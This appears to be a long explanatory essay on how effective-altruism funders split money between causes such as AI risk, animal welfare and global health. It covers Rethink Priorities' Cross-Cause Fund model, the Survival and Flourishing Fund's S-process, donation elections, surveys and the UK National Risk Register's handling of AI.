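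Nash bargaining finds compromises like this. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* compares the worldviews to delegates in a "moral parliament" who have to negotiate a fair split. For each possible allocation, we calculate how much each delegate gains compared with having no deal, raise each gain to the power of that delegate's credence, and multiply the results. We then choose the allocation with the largest product. In the example above, that is the third fund. If two delegates with credences of 80 and 20 per cent each care about only one fund, those funds get $8 million and $2 million. Multiplying one delegate's scores by 10³¹ doesn't change the choice, because it multiplies the product for every allocation by the same amount.

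But somebody has to decide what happens if there is no deal, and that choice can change the result even when the procedure and the credences stay the same. With the walkthrough's scores, if no deal means that nobody gives anything, Nash's solution sends practically all the money to GiveWell, because the sceptical delegate would rather give nothing than accept even a small grant to biosecurity. If no deal means that each delegate spends its own share, the split stays at $8 million and $2 million.

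Rethink Priorities doesn't know which method is best, so it averages their allocations, weighted by its credence in each method. If a donor put half the weight on dividing by credence and half on maximising expected choiceworthiness, biosecurity would get $6 million and GiveWell $4 million. The organisation advises giving no single method more than half the weight, and it favours bargaining methods because they prevent one extreme worldview from dominating the budget. Averaging is a reasonable hedge, but it is itself a method, and somebody has to choose the weights. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, says he chose the aggregation methods.

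### How much a shrimp counts

The walkthrough's last example divides $100 million among people with different views about animals. Human-focused longtermists have 45 per cent of the credence, animal advocates 40 per cent, and sceptics who care only about humans 15 per cent, and each group controls its share of the money. Animal welfare gets $40 million, half of it for cage-free campaigns, while biosecurity gets $27 million, nuclear policy $18 million and GiveWell $15 million. The AI fund gets nothing, as in every other example in the walkthrough.

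The animal advocates in this example count a year of a chicken's suffering as 0.4 of the human unit, a fish's as 0.3, a shrimp's as 0.1 and other invertebrates' as 0.05. The fund's moral weights draw on Rethink Priorities' earlier Moral Weight Project, which compared species by welfare range, the gap between the best and worst experiences an animal can have, and adjusted for the chance that the animal feels anything. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that small changes in the weights for invertebrates can redirect a lot of money because there are so many invertebrates.

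Vasco Grilo, another forum user, objected that the quiz in Donor Compass leaves out a large range of reasonable views. A user can choose that only humans matter. In the next option up, a shrimp counts for 0.1 per cent of a human, but shrimps have about a millionth as many neurons as humans. Grilo proposed letting users set the weight equal to the ratio of neurons raised to a power of their choice:

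| Power | Weight of a shrimp relative to a human |
|---|---|
| 0.188, which Grilo says roughly fits Rethink Priorities' own estimates | about 7% |
| 0.5 | 0.1%, the lowest option above zero |
| 1 | 0.0001% |

People who think welfare is proportional to neuron count therefore have to choose between zero and a weight a thousand times too high. Davis replied that the quiz is a simplification and that users with detailed views should use the advanced mode, which accepts any weight. Grilo answered that the default options should still cover the main reasonable positions. His objection is reasonable, since most people will never open the advanced mode.

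Rethink Priorities has since split each worldview's single weight for an animal into two estimates, the probability that its welfare matters at all and how much it matters if it does. A chicken with a 50 per cent chance of feeling pain as intensely as we do has the same average weight as one that certainly feels it half as intensely. But helping the first chicken may achieve nothing, so a risk-averse donor may prefer to help the second.

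### If AI changes everything else

AI could also affect how much good the other seven funds do. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone in ten years, a child saved from malaria today gains only ten years of life. If AI makes a cheap vaccine possible, bed nets may soon be unnecessary.

At launch, the model accounted for this by applying a flat 40 per cent discount to every fund except the AI fund. Davis chose that figure after informally asking several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI laboratories, and called it an approximation with no rigorous model behind it. One reader doubted that 46 per cent of the money should go to animal welfare, given the speed of AI progress, and asked how much the discount mattered. Davis answered that raising it to 90 per cent would hardly increase AI's share.

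The walkthrough's scores show how this can happen. For the risk-neutral donor, a 90 per cent discount on every fund except the AI fund leaves biosecurity with 1.12 × 10³⁰, still just ahead of the AI fund's 1.10 × 10³⁰. For the sceptical donor, the same discount leaves GiveWell with about 2,000. This donor gives the AI fund a negative score and so would choose GiveWell at any discount below 100 per cent.

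The discount also confused people who tried the quiz. One user, who went through it with a colleague, couldn't tell what 20 or 50 per cent would mean on a slider labelled as AI's priority over other causes. Someone reading quickly might take 0 per cent to mean that AI risk doesn't matter, when it means no adjustment to the other funds. The same user complained that the quiz gave a final split without explaining how the answers had produced it.

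By November 2026 Rethink Priorities had replaced the flat discount and changed several other parts of the model, as Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* sets out.

| | Launch, May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation methods | Nine | Six |
| Effects of AI on other causes | One discount for every fund except the AI fund, set at 40% | A separate multiplier for each fund, above or below 1, with extinction modelled separately |
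| Effects in later years | One discount factor for each period | Separate factors for effects that fade and for cluelessness |
| Animals | One weight for each species | A probability that the animal matters, and a weight if it does |
| Unit | A year of human life | A year of human life with a disability |

In May, Davis said he wanted different adjustments for biosecurity and nuclear weapons because AI could make those dangers worse. The new multipliers allow that. Laura Duffy, who worked on the model, had admitted that a single discount factor mixed up two reasons for ignoring the distant future: not knowing whether our actions will help, and not caring about people who may never exist. The new version has a separate factor for the first reason, cluelessness. These changes are good evidence that the method can change in response to argument, but they also make results from different months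 hard to compare.

### The recommended split

The launch split gave 46 per cent to animal welfare, according to the reader who questioned that share. This included 13 per cent for the EA Animal Welfare Fund, according to Laing. The AI fund shared the remaining 54 per cent with biosecurity, nuclear policy and the two health funds. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that the division among the three catastrophe funds, which determines AI's share, deserves less confidence than the rest of the split because it depends on highly uncertain assumptions about how much extinction risk comes from each danger.

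Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first round distributed more than $700,000 using the split recommended at the time. If that split also gave animals 46 per cent, about $320,000 went to animals and about $380,000 to the other five funds.

Rethink Priorities calculates the split for a budget of $200 million, almost 300 times the amount in that first round. Since $700,000 is less than one of the model's $2 million steps, diminishing returns would hardly affect it. A single donor with $700,000 who followed the procedure from the start would spread the money less widely. Rethink Priorities replies that each gift is part of a "megadonor" whose combined giving is large enough to have diminishing returns. This is persuasive if other donors are giving to the same funds in roughly the recommended proportions. If they aren't, the fund should consider how much each recipient already has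 and add to the best one, as the community did in the opening two-line example.

The assumed budget of $200 million is also large for some recipients. A tenth of it would match everything Longview's AI fund raised in its first nine months. Rethink Priorities says it recommends giving some funds several times their current budget, so it pays out part of the money quickly and may keep the rest until good opportunities appear.

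It also gives three reasons why AI risk doesn't get everything: AI projects are speculative, people are suffering now, and even slight risk aversion favours spreading the money. The last reason doesn't follow from the walkthrough, in which a donor with a single worldview gives the first $10 million to one fund, whatever their attitude to risk. A more sceptical donor moves all of it from biosecurity to GiveWell. The spread comes from doubt about which worldview is right and, with a larger budget, also from diminishing returns.

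### Explicit numbers or informed judgement

Rethink Priorities argues that anyone who divides money among causes already relies on moral weights, attitudes to risk and guesses about effectiveness, whether or not they write them down. Nobody can hold all of these in their head and apply them consistently to eight funds. People who try tend to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily, and may not be able to explain their answer. If the assumptions are in a spreadsheet, two people who disagree about AI can find out whether they differ on the danger, the effectiveness of the work, or the value of future lives.

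Numbers are also more precise than words. A 1 per cent chance of success and a 0.001 per cent chance may both sound unlikely, but the first is a thousand times as large.

80,000 Hours dropped its scores partly to avoid false precision. Rethink Priorities accepts that a model can give false confidence, and says that many nearby allocations are probably just as defensible as its own. It still publishes a single split because the fund can't use a range to decide where to send each dollar. That is a good reason to use one split, but the fund could also publish the range of splits that different aggregation methods or worldviews recommend. If AI's share ranged from zero to 60 per cent, donors would learn more from that than from the average.

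A spreadsheet doesn't stop its makers from adjusting the inputs until they like the result. Rethink Priorities replies that once it has fixed the formulas it has to follow them, and that outsiders can see where a calculation goes wrong. Davis adds that many inputs have effects too hard to predict for anyone to use them to steer the answer. He says it is obvious which way changing the animal weights or the effectiveness of each area would move the result, but that these inputs are also the easiest for critics to check.

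A model also has to improve a fund's allocation by enough to cover the cost of building it. Spending $1 million on modelling to allocate $200 million would require the money to do at least 0.5 per cent more good, which seems achievable if causes differ as much as the model suggests. Rethink Priorities claims that an improvement of 0.001 per cent could justify that spending for a donor allocating hundreds of millions of dollars, but 0.001 per cent of $200 million is only $2,000. Spending $1 million on modelling would be much harder to justify for a fund that has distributed $700,000.

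### Who chose the assumptions

Laing objected mainly to the makeup of the team. He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to rank the researchers' interests, and it found a strong leaning towards animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, with nobody especially interested in global health. He argued that the results of a project with perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions can depend on who makes them, just as two excellent economists, Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman, reach nearly opposite conclusions. He didn't question the quality of the team's work.

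Davis replied that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, including his own, and that this is why it publishes its assumptions. He said Claude had looked at the wrong people, because the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and he himself had started a health charity. He compared Laing's test to suspecting GiveWell of bias because many of its staff know about malaria, when they may have been hired because malaria matters. He also said he hears the opposite complaints, that the fund is too friendly to health or catastrophic risks, and he asked critics to name specific inputs they thought wrong.

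Laing had a good reason for not being fully convinced. Nobody else has built a comparable model, so readers can't compare rival schools as they would in economics. Davis agreed that he would like other groups to build one.

Rethink Priorities may also be biased by its funding. It has received grants from Longview, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Navigation Fund and Coefficient Giving, and has done paid research for Coefficient and GiveWell. These organisations run every recipient fund except Sentinel Bio. Rethink Priorities discloses these relationships and says it assesses each fund independently. Because nearly all the recipients have paid it, it has no obvious financial reason to favour AI over hens, but it might be reluctant to tell any of them that their work does little good.

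### Assumptions that move the most money

A reader called Clara asked whether the model is very sensitive to giving any weight to effects more than 500 years away, and Duffy confirmed that it can be. The walkthrough uses a discount factor of 0.10 for that period. The donor would have to reduce it to about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ to bring biosecurity's score down to GiveWell's, so for practical purposes any weight above zero lets those distant effects determine the result.

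Duffy answered that the fund doesn't have to make that choice once for all its money. The model used 14 worldviews at launch, and five of them, which together held 30 per cent of the credence, gave no weight to anything more than a century away. This limits the influence of the far future under rules that give each worldview a share or a veto, but not under expected choiceworthiness, where one worldview's enormous scores can still dominate.

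The figure of 10³² also assumes a time of perils, with much less danger later. Duffy said the team had largely adopted this assumption because people who work on catastrophic risks commonly hold it and because it made the calculation manageable. She acknowledged that the danger might never fall, or might rise and fall repeatedly, and said the model could be improved by including other paths. As Thorstad showed, the figure would be far smaller if the danger persisted.

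The sceptical rule also depends on a judgement call. Rethink Priorities says it chose to start the discount at the 97.5th percentile and that another threshold would have produced different results. Under the rule, a project with a 5 per cent chance of a huge success keeps about half its expected benefit, and one with a 1 per cent chance loses almost all of it. Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion programme, with a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, would get no credit. Many people would say that a 1 per cent chance of preventing human extinction deserves serious attention, and the rule includes no justification for counting it so much less than a 5 per cent chance.

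The model also treats two kinds of falling returns alike, as lower effectiveness. Extra AI policy grants might be less likely to succeed, or they might annoy officials and hurt the chances of earlier grants. A risk-averse donor should care which of these happens. Rethink Priorities thinks the second problem is most likely among AI funders, because several of them try to influence policy in the same countries.

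### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't yet cover climate change, the protection of democracy, or efforts to attract more donors and researchers. Rethink Priorities is assessing the first two and has the welfare of digital minds on its longer-term list. A cause that isn't in the model gets no money, however good it might be, and the published split can't show what donors are missing.

The model also leaves out some moral views. One commenter objected that the default inputs give 60 per cent credence to consequentialism, the family of views that judge actions by their results. He prefers W. D. Ross's theory that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming people, which can conflict. Rethink Priorities grants that the model can only imitate such theories' recommendations, because it must give every fund a single number, and Ross's reasoning doesn't work that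 way.

Side effects are even harder. Grilo pointed out that better conditions for hens change how much feed they eat, which changes how much land farmers use and so how many ants and termites live in the soil. On some estimates, the effect on the insects is larger than the effect on the hens, and nobody knows whether it is good or bad. Duffy said that the team lacked a framework for including such effects fairly across all the funds. Grilo and Laing noted that the model includes effects more than 500 years away, which are also extremely uncertain. Duffy thought the cases differed because researchers have established ways of modelling extinction risk and mostly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil insects is good or bad. But it is also uncertain whether an AI safety grant does good or harm, and the model still includes its effects.

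### Checking one number

The Cross-Cause Fund is much more open than Coefficient Giving, which publishes no credence for any worldview. Donors can see the fund's worldviews, credences and moral weights, and can run the model with different ones. Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* explains how to inspect the estimates for each recipient, though it warns that there is a lot of data.

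An exchange after the Rethink Priorities announcement of the first distribution shows how such a check can work. Grilo asked how the team had reached its range of 3.6 to 22 hens helped per dollar by The Humane League, which campaigns against cages. Duffy described the steps:

1. The charity evaluator Animal Charity Evaluators estimated 2 to 44 hens per dollar, with a best guess of 11. Duffy's version of this estimate had an average of 14.
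2. The Humane League's own report gave 2 hens per dollar for 2015 to 2024, without counting hens that its campaigns would help sooner.
3. Duffy multiplied the second figure by 6 to 15 to allow for that, then cut the result by 70 per cent because the next dollar probably does less good than the average past dollar. This gives 3.6 to 9.
4. Giving both estimates equal weight produced an average of 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29.

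The published 22 was a typing mistake, which Duffy corrected. Grilo then asked why she had cut only the second estimate, since the first also measured past spending. Halving the first would have lowered the combined figure from 10 to about 7. Duffy called the 70 per cent "a rough guess", but an outsider could find it, question it and work out what difference it made.

Doing the same for AI is harder. No evaluator counts catastrophes averted per dollar, and Longview offers its report on the AI fund's first grants to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. Smaller donors can see the score that Rethink Priorities gives the fund, but can't use that report to judge whether the grants deserve it. Rethink Priorities has promised a detailed analysis of how much each input affects the split, and was still preparing it in November 2026.

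## Pooling the judgement of many people

Rethink Priorities' model depends on one team's estimates. Another approach is to ask several people to judge the options separately and then combine their answers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, does this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund calls its method the S-process. The "S" stands for simulation, because participants use an app that simulates how their opinions would divide the money.

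### From opinions to grants

In each round, a panel of recommenders reads the applications. For each applicant, a recommender estimates how much good the first dollar would do, how many dollars the applicant could use before more money became useless, and how quickly the value falls in between. These estimates define a curve of marginal value. Recommenders who see too few good projects can assign some of the money to an imaginary applicant called "hold", which keeps it for a later round.

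The recommenders then discuss the applicants over several meetings. The app shows where they disagree most, and they can revise their curves until a deadline. In an early round, which gave out $9.6 million, the app then simulated the six recommenders taking turns. At each turn, one of them gave $1,000 to whichever applicant they thought would do the most good with it.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have $30,000 to give and take turns giving $10,000 at a time. Each of them scores the value of giving the next $10,000 to each of three applicants.

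| | First $10,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: AI laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana: vaccine group | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana: forecasting project | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben: AI laboratory | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Ben: vaccine group | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben: forecasting project | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Ana goes first and gives $10,000 to the AI laboratory. Ben would also have chosen the laboratory if he had gone first, but he values its second $10,000 at only 6, so he funds the forecasting project, which he scores at 8. Both repeat their choices in the second round. In the third, Ana switches to the vaccine group and Ben funds the forecasters again. The next table compares this result with some alternatives.

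| Rule | AI laboratory | Vaccine group | Forecasting project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns, Ana first | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Taking turns, Ben first | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Averaging the two sets of scores | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Ana directs all the money | $40,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

When Ana goes first, the forecasting project gets half the money, although she thinks it is almost worthless. The result would be the same even if she thought it harmful, because the lowest score she can give is zero. The order matters much less in the real process because each turn allocates less money.

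The last row shows why the amount of money each recommender directs matters. Tallinn sets that amount by drawing his own curves for how much he values deferring to each recommender. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, he could also adjust the final grants.

The curves give applicants a reason to ask for more than they need. By default, the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line from the first dollar to the last useful one. Suppose a recommender stops paying when that value has fallen by half. An applicant who could use $1 million then gets $500,000, while an equally good one who could use only $100,000 gets $50,000. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for this, but in the early round they didn't do so fully.

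The recommenders also hesitated to enter extreme scores. People who estimate the good done per dollar often find that one project is 100 or 1,000 times as good as another, as Greaves and MacAskill did with AI safety and bed nets. In the early round nobody entered differences that large, so the scores worked mostly as rankings. This keeps the money spread out, but it also means the curves don't show how much better the recommenders think one project is than another.

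### The 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, well above the $10 million to $20 million the fund had planned. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* uses the recipients' websites to sort the grants by cause, which the announcement doesn't do. Its low figures count only grants to groups that clearly work mainly in an area, and its high figures add all the money for groups that work partly in it.

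| Area | Best guess | Low to high | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2 million to $30.6 million | 86% |
| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3 million to $2.9 million | 7% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | $0.03 million to $0.3 million | under 1% |
| Everything else | $2.1 million | $1.3 million to $2.9 million | 6% |

AI's share is between 82 and 89 per cent even if every doubtful case is classified the same way. A rougher count for 2024 puts AI funding at about $15 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) gives a total of $19.86 million for the whole 2024 round, so AI's share was about three-quarters. Differences in how people sorted the groups may explain part of the rise since then.

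Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, in three panels. The main panel had six members and directed $15 million. The freedom and fairness panels had three members each, and the fund had planned for each panel to direct $2 million to $4 million. The freedom panel directed $14 million and the fairness panel $1.8 million, so a member of the freedom panel directed, on average, nearly eight times as much as a member of the fairness panel.

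The remaining $3.6 million came from a simulated recommender whose curves are the unweighted average of everyone's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses it alongside the real recommenders, and it tends to help applicants with broad but moderate support. FAR AI, a research group, got $676,000 of its $919,000 this way. PIBBSS, another research group, got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 from the freedom panel and nothing from the simulated recommender. The other recommenders may still have liked PIBBSS but directed their money elsewhere because it was already funded.

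An outsider can see how much each panel gave to each applicant, but not the curves behind those sums. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, got $54,000 in 2024 and $1.6 million in 2025. Nearly all of the larger sum came from the freedom panel, and at least two of that panel's three members were the same in both years. An outsider can't tell from the published sums what mattered most in the increase. The institute may have made a better application, or a recommender may have changed their mind. It may also have benefited from agreeing to take most of the money as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give too. Applicants who accepted such pledges got a boost in the algorithm.

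The 86 per cent also doesn't measure how much the panel thinks AI deserves. The recommenders compared groups that applied to a fund known for supporting AI safety, and Tallinn gives them guidance on his priorities. In the early round, any recommender who controlled all the money would have returned a substantial part of it. The panel spent nearly all of it only because its members liked different projects. A larger or more varied panel can therefore spend more on AI even if no member thinks AI is more important than before.

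For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with $2 million to $4 million planned for each. It set these budgets, which together made up 30 per cent of its planned giving, before any recommender had scored an application. The main round then recommended $63 million, far more than planned, so the three new rounds would make up between 9 and 16 per cent of the total if they keep to their budgets. Recommenders with expertise in each theme judge only that theme's applications. Nobody in the process has to compare a climate project with an AI project, so the organisers decide the split between those causes.

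### Votes and surveys

A community can also let all its members vote. The Effective Altruism Forum has run donation elections, in which users vote on which charities should share a pool of money. This gives many more people a say than the S-process does, but the result depends on how the organisers count the votes.

Suppose 100 people vote for one charity each, and the three leading charities share the pool in proportion to their votes. Forty people vote for AI safety, but they split 15, 13 and 12 among three charities. A hen charity gets 35 votes and a malaria charity gets 25. The leading three have 75 votes in total, and the only AI charity among them has 15, so AI safety gets 20 per cent of the money.

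Now suppose the organisers remove the least popular charity, pass each of its votes to that voter's next choice, and repeat until three charities remain. If the AI supporters all prefer another AI charity to hens or malaria, their 40 votes end up with one charity. AI then gets 40 per cent of the money, twice its previous share, although nobody has changed their mind.

Voters may also know little about the charities, and they have less reason than a recommender to spend days finding out. Regular forum users are probably more committed to the forum's usual causes than people who give 10 per cent of their income and never visit. An election can show how its voters want to use the pool, but it is weak evidence of what the whole community wants.

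Surveys can reach more people. The 2022 survey that showed 80,000 Hours' influence had about 3,480 respondents, a large number for a movement of this size, but members chose whether to answer. Surveys can also miss people who have left. Suppose 50 of a community's 100 members put AI first, and 20 of the others leave because they dislike the focus on AI. In the next survey, 50 of the remaining 80 members, or 63 per cent, will put AI first. The community will seem more convinced, although no one has changed their view.

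The wording of the question matters too. If members rate AI risk at 4.5 out of 5 and global health at 4, they consider AI risk more important on average, but it doesn't follow that AI should get 53 per cent of the money. They may think that AI safety already has enough donors. To find out how members would divide a budget, researchers need to ask them directly, and specify whose money it is and what others already spend.

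### Agreeing on a priority without agreeing on a sum

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pollsters have since asked several groups about the same statement.

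| Who answered | When | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | about 40% |
| 89 people at a public talk at Harvard, before it began | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people, after the talk | March 2026 | 96% |

All of these results come from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The talk was about Soares's own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the attendees were already unusually worried. Half of the roughly 180 attendees completed both surveys. Before the talk, their median estimate of the risk was between 40 and 60 per cent, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without that assumption, gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

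The voters' poll is the best guide to national opinion, but it is more than three years old. The two Harvard results are hard to compare because the respondents differed and AI advanced a great deal between the two. Still, the gap between 40 and 93 per cent shows how much a result can depend on who answers.

Even if everyone agreed with the statement, it wouldn't set a budget. Somebody who wants to spend $1 billion a year on AI safety can sign it, and so can Jones, who has suggested about $100 billion. Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't narrow the range much. Shulman and Thornley's ten-year package gives about $300 billion to pandemics and at most $10 billion to nuclear war, so a comparable budget for AI could be anywhere between those sums.

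The talk also shows how discussion can move a group. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate of the risk, 29 raised it. Among the 15 who had heard little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them, though we can't conclude much from ten people. Kestin and Soares note that some attendees may have felt pressure to give higher answers. The newcomers may have learned something true or trusted a persuasive speaker, but either way their answers were no longer independent, because they had all just heard the same case.

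### Dividing money between risks

Even when a survey asks people to divide a sum between several dangers, they may divide it badly. The philosopher Adam Elga and his colleagues Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths gave participants a fixed budget to spend on several independent existential risks. Humanity survives only if it escapes all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of escaping each one.

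This can make the best strategy surprising. Suppose we have a 4 per cent chance of surviving one danger and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, so our overall chance is 1.6 per cent. Raising the 4 to 9 would give an overall chance of 3.6 per cent (9% × 40%), while raising the 40 to 80 would give only 3.2 per cent (4% × 80%). The smaller increase helps more because a chance that starts very low can more than double with a gain of a few points.

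On average, the participants spread their budgets more evenly than the best strategy required, putting too little into the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. For example, suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one danger and an 80 per cent chance of surviving another, and a budget can add 20 percentage points in total. Spending it all on the worse danger gives a 24 per cent chance of surviving both (30% × 80%), while splitting it equally gives 18 per cent (20% × 90%).

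In one of the study's examples, the chances of dying from the three dangers were 98, 91 and 57 per cent, which left an overall chance of survival below 0.1 per cent. A reader objected that real risks are nothing like this. If the risks are small, the benefits of reducing them nearly add up, and a donor should buy the largest reduction per dollar. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when the chance of surviving each danger is above 90 per cent. If the chances of surviving two dangers are 90 and 99 per cent, adding a percentage point to the lower chance is worth only 10 per cent more than adding one to the higher. At 80 and 99 per cent, it is worth 24 per cent more.

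The objection is right for most estimates of AI risk, but not for all. If Hinton's estimate of 50 per cent is right, cutting AI risk by one percentage point raises our chance of survival about twice as much as cutting a very small risk by one point. If Yudkowsky's estimate of above 95 per cent is right, cutting AI risk helps at least 20 times as much, because AI would probably later kill the people saved by stopping a pandemic.

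The habit of dividing money evenly can waste some of it even when the risks are small, because diminishing returns justify spreading money somewhat, but not necessarily in equal shares.

Asking more people wouldn't solve this, because most of them would make the same mistake. Elga and his colleagues suggest showing people several complete budgets, each labelled with the overall reduction in risk, and asking them to choose one. The S-process app already shows recommenders how their scores would divide the money. It could also show how each division would change the total risk, if someone could estimate that.

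### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Pooling works well when people's mistakes are independent. Suppose the correct share of a budget for AI risk is 40 per cent, and each judge typically misses it by 20 percentage points, some too high and some too low. The average of 12 judges will typically miss by about 6 points, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of judges.

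Suppose the right answer is 40 per cent, but the organiser chooses 12 people who work on AI, and such people tend to answer 25 points too high. Their average will be around 65 per cent. Adding a hundred more judges from the same field will bring the average closer to 65, not 40. The panel will look more reliable because its average hardly changes from one round to the next.

Judges can also share mistakes because they read the same essays or trust the same friends. If half the variance in their errors is shared, the pooled estimate of 12 judges is typically off by about 15 points, and that of a thousand would still be off by 14. In the early S-process round, recommenders had little time to investigate and often relied on reputations and earlier impressions. Some grants worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more were made with little research. Most of the money went to groups openly associated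 with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal tie to the movement.

Taking turns creates another problem, because the most enthusiastic recommender can fund a project alone. Suppose six recommenders score a project that is truly worth 5 points, and their scores typically miss by 2 in either direction. The highest score will be about 7.5 on average. Philosophers call a related danger the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the most likely to act. Averaging the scores would avoid this problem, but it would also reject a strange project whose value only one expert can see.

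In the early round, any recommender could originally keep an applicant's name off the public list of grants, though the applicant would still get the money. The recommenders voted unanimously to give up this power, partly because they worried that anyone who didn't use it would seem to endorse the grant. This made the results more transparent but did nothing to stop a harmful grant.

Tallinn tries to avoid choosing a uniform panel. In the early round he looked for a variety of views, mixed new and returning recommenders, and left part of the selection to chance. Running several panels at once also shows how much the grants depend on who judges. In 2025 all three panels could consider every eligible application. The freedom panel's three largest grants went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, PIBBSS and a technology policy centre at RAND, and the fairness panel gave nothing to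 any of them. The fairness panel's largest grant, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got $7,000 from the freedom panel. Both panels still gave most of their money to groups working on AI. A panel of people who work on malaria or farm animals, with the same applications and the option of sending money to their own fields, would be a much better test of whether AI should get 86 per cent.

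## Ranking AI beside other dangers in national risk registers

Governments also pool expert judgement, and the United Kingdom publishes part of the result in its National Risk Register. The full assessment is classified, and officials use it to prepare for emergencies. The public register places pandemics, floods, power cuts and terrorist attacks on one grid, according to how likely each is and how much harm it would do. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July, does not list AI as a separate risk on the grid.

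### From a scenario to a place on the grid

The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how officials assess each risk. They write a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They then estimate the chance that it will happen within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyber attacks. The period for malicious acts is shorter because those threats change faster.

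Officials also score seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, people's behaviour, security, international order and the environment. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the scores, and the government plots each risk's overall impact against its likelihood. The next table gives the likelihood bands and two of the harm scales.

| Score | Chance of the scenario | Deaths | Economic cost |
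|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 9 to 40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 41 to 200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The scales for harm come from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). The likelihood bands are the same in the 2026 edition. The top band starts at only 25 per cent because all the events in the register are fairly unlikely.

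A pandemic shows how the steps work. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic* sets out the scenario from the 2023 edition, in which half the population falls ill, 4 per cent of those people need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die. In a country of about 67 million people, that means 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The scenario assumes that nothing slows the disease, neither government measures nor people staying at home. In 2026 the government rates a pandemic 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

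An internal assessment by the UK government (2024), which the public inquiry into Covid-19 has put online, gives the points behind the impact score.

| Kind of harm | Points for a pandemic | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | 35 | 45 |
| Human welfare | 30 | 35 |
| Security | 13 | 20 |
| International order | 10 | 25 |
| Behaviour | 10 | 10 |
| Economy | 5 | 5 |
| Environment | 0 | 5 |
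| Total | 103 | 145 |

The maximums are all multiples of five, probably because officials scored several indicators from 0 to 5 under most headings. If so, essential services can count for nine times as many points as the environment because they have nine times as many indicators. A total built this way contains moral weights, though perhaps nobody chose them as moral judgments. The government says it combines the scores into one but doesn't explain how 103 points become a 5, so a reader who would weight the harms differently can't recalculate the result.

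### Where AI appears instead

The government classifies risks as acute or chronic. An acute risk is a distinct event, such as a fire or a flood, that calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk wears down the economy, security or way of life over many years. Only acute risks go on the grid, and the government treats AI as chronic, along with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

Chronic risks last appeared in the register itself in 2020. In its *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the Cabinet Office discussed AI briefly without scoring it and promised a new process for assessing chronic risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, responded to the 2023 edition by asking that this process cover extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead.

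The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, describes 26 risks, including the "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence". It gives none of them a likelihood or impact score, because the government considers these risks so systemic and long-lasting that the usual estimates of probability and impact work less well. The government used workshops and scenarios instead, and the analysis describes a short-term trajectory and some longer-term uncertainties for each risk.

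The AI chapter covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, job losses, energy use and an arms race between countries. It also notes that someone might use AI to design a biological weapon, and that AI may advance faster than safety measures. It doesn't mention people losing control of an AI system.

In February 2026, someone asked in Parliament whether the next edition of the register would include loss of control over AI. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. He gave no scores from it. The 2026 guide, published five months later, still describes AI as a chronic risk.

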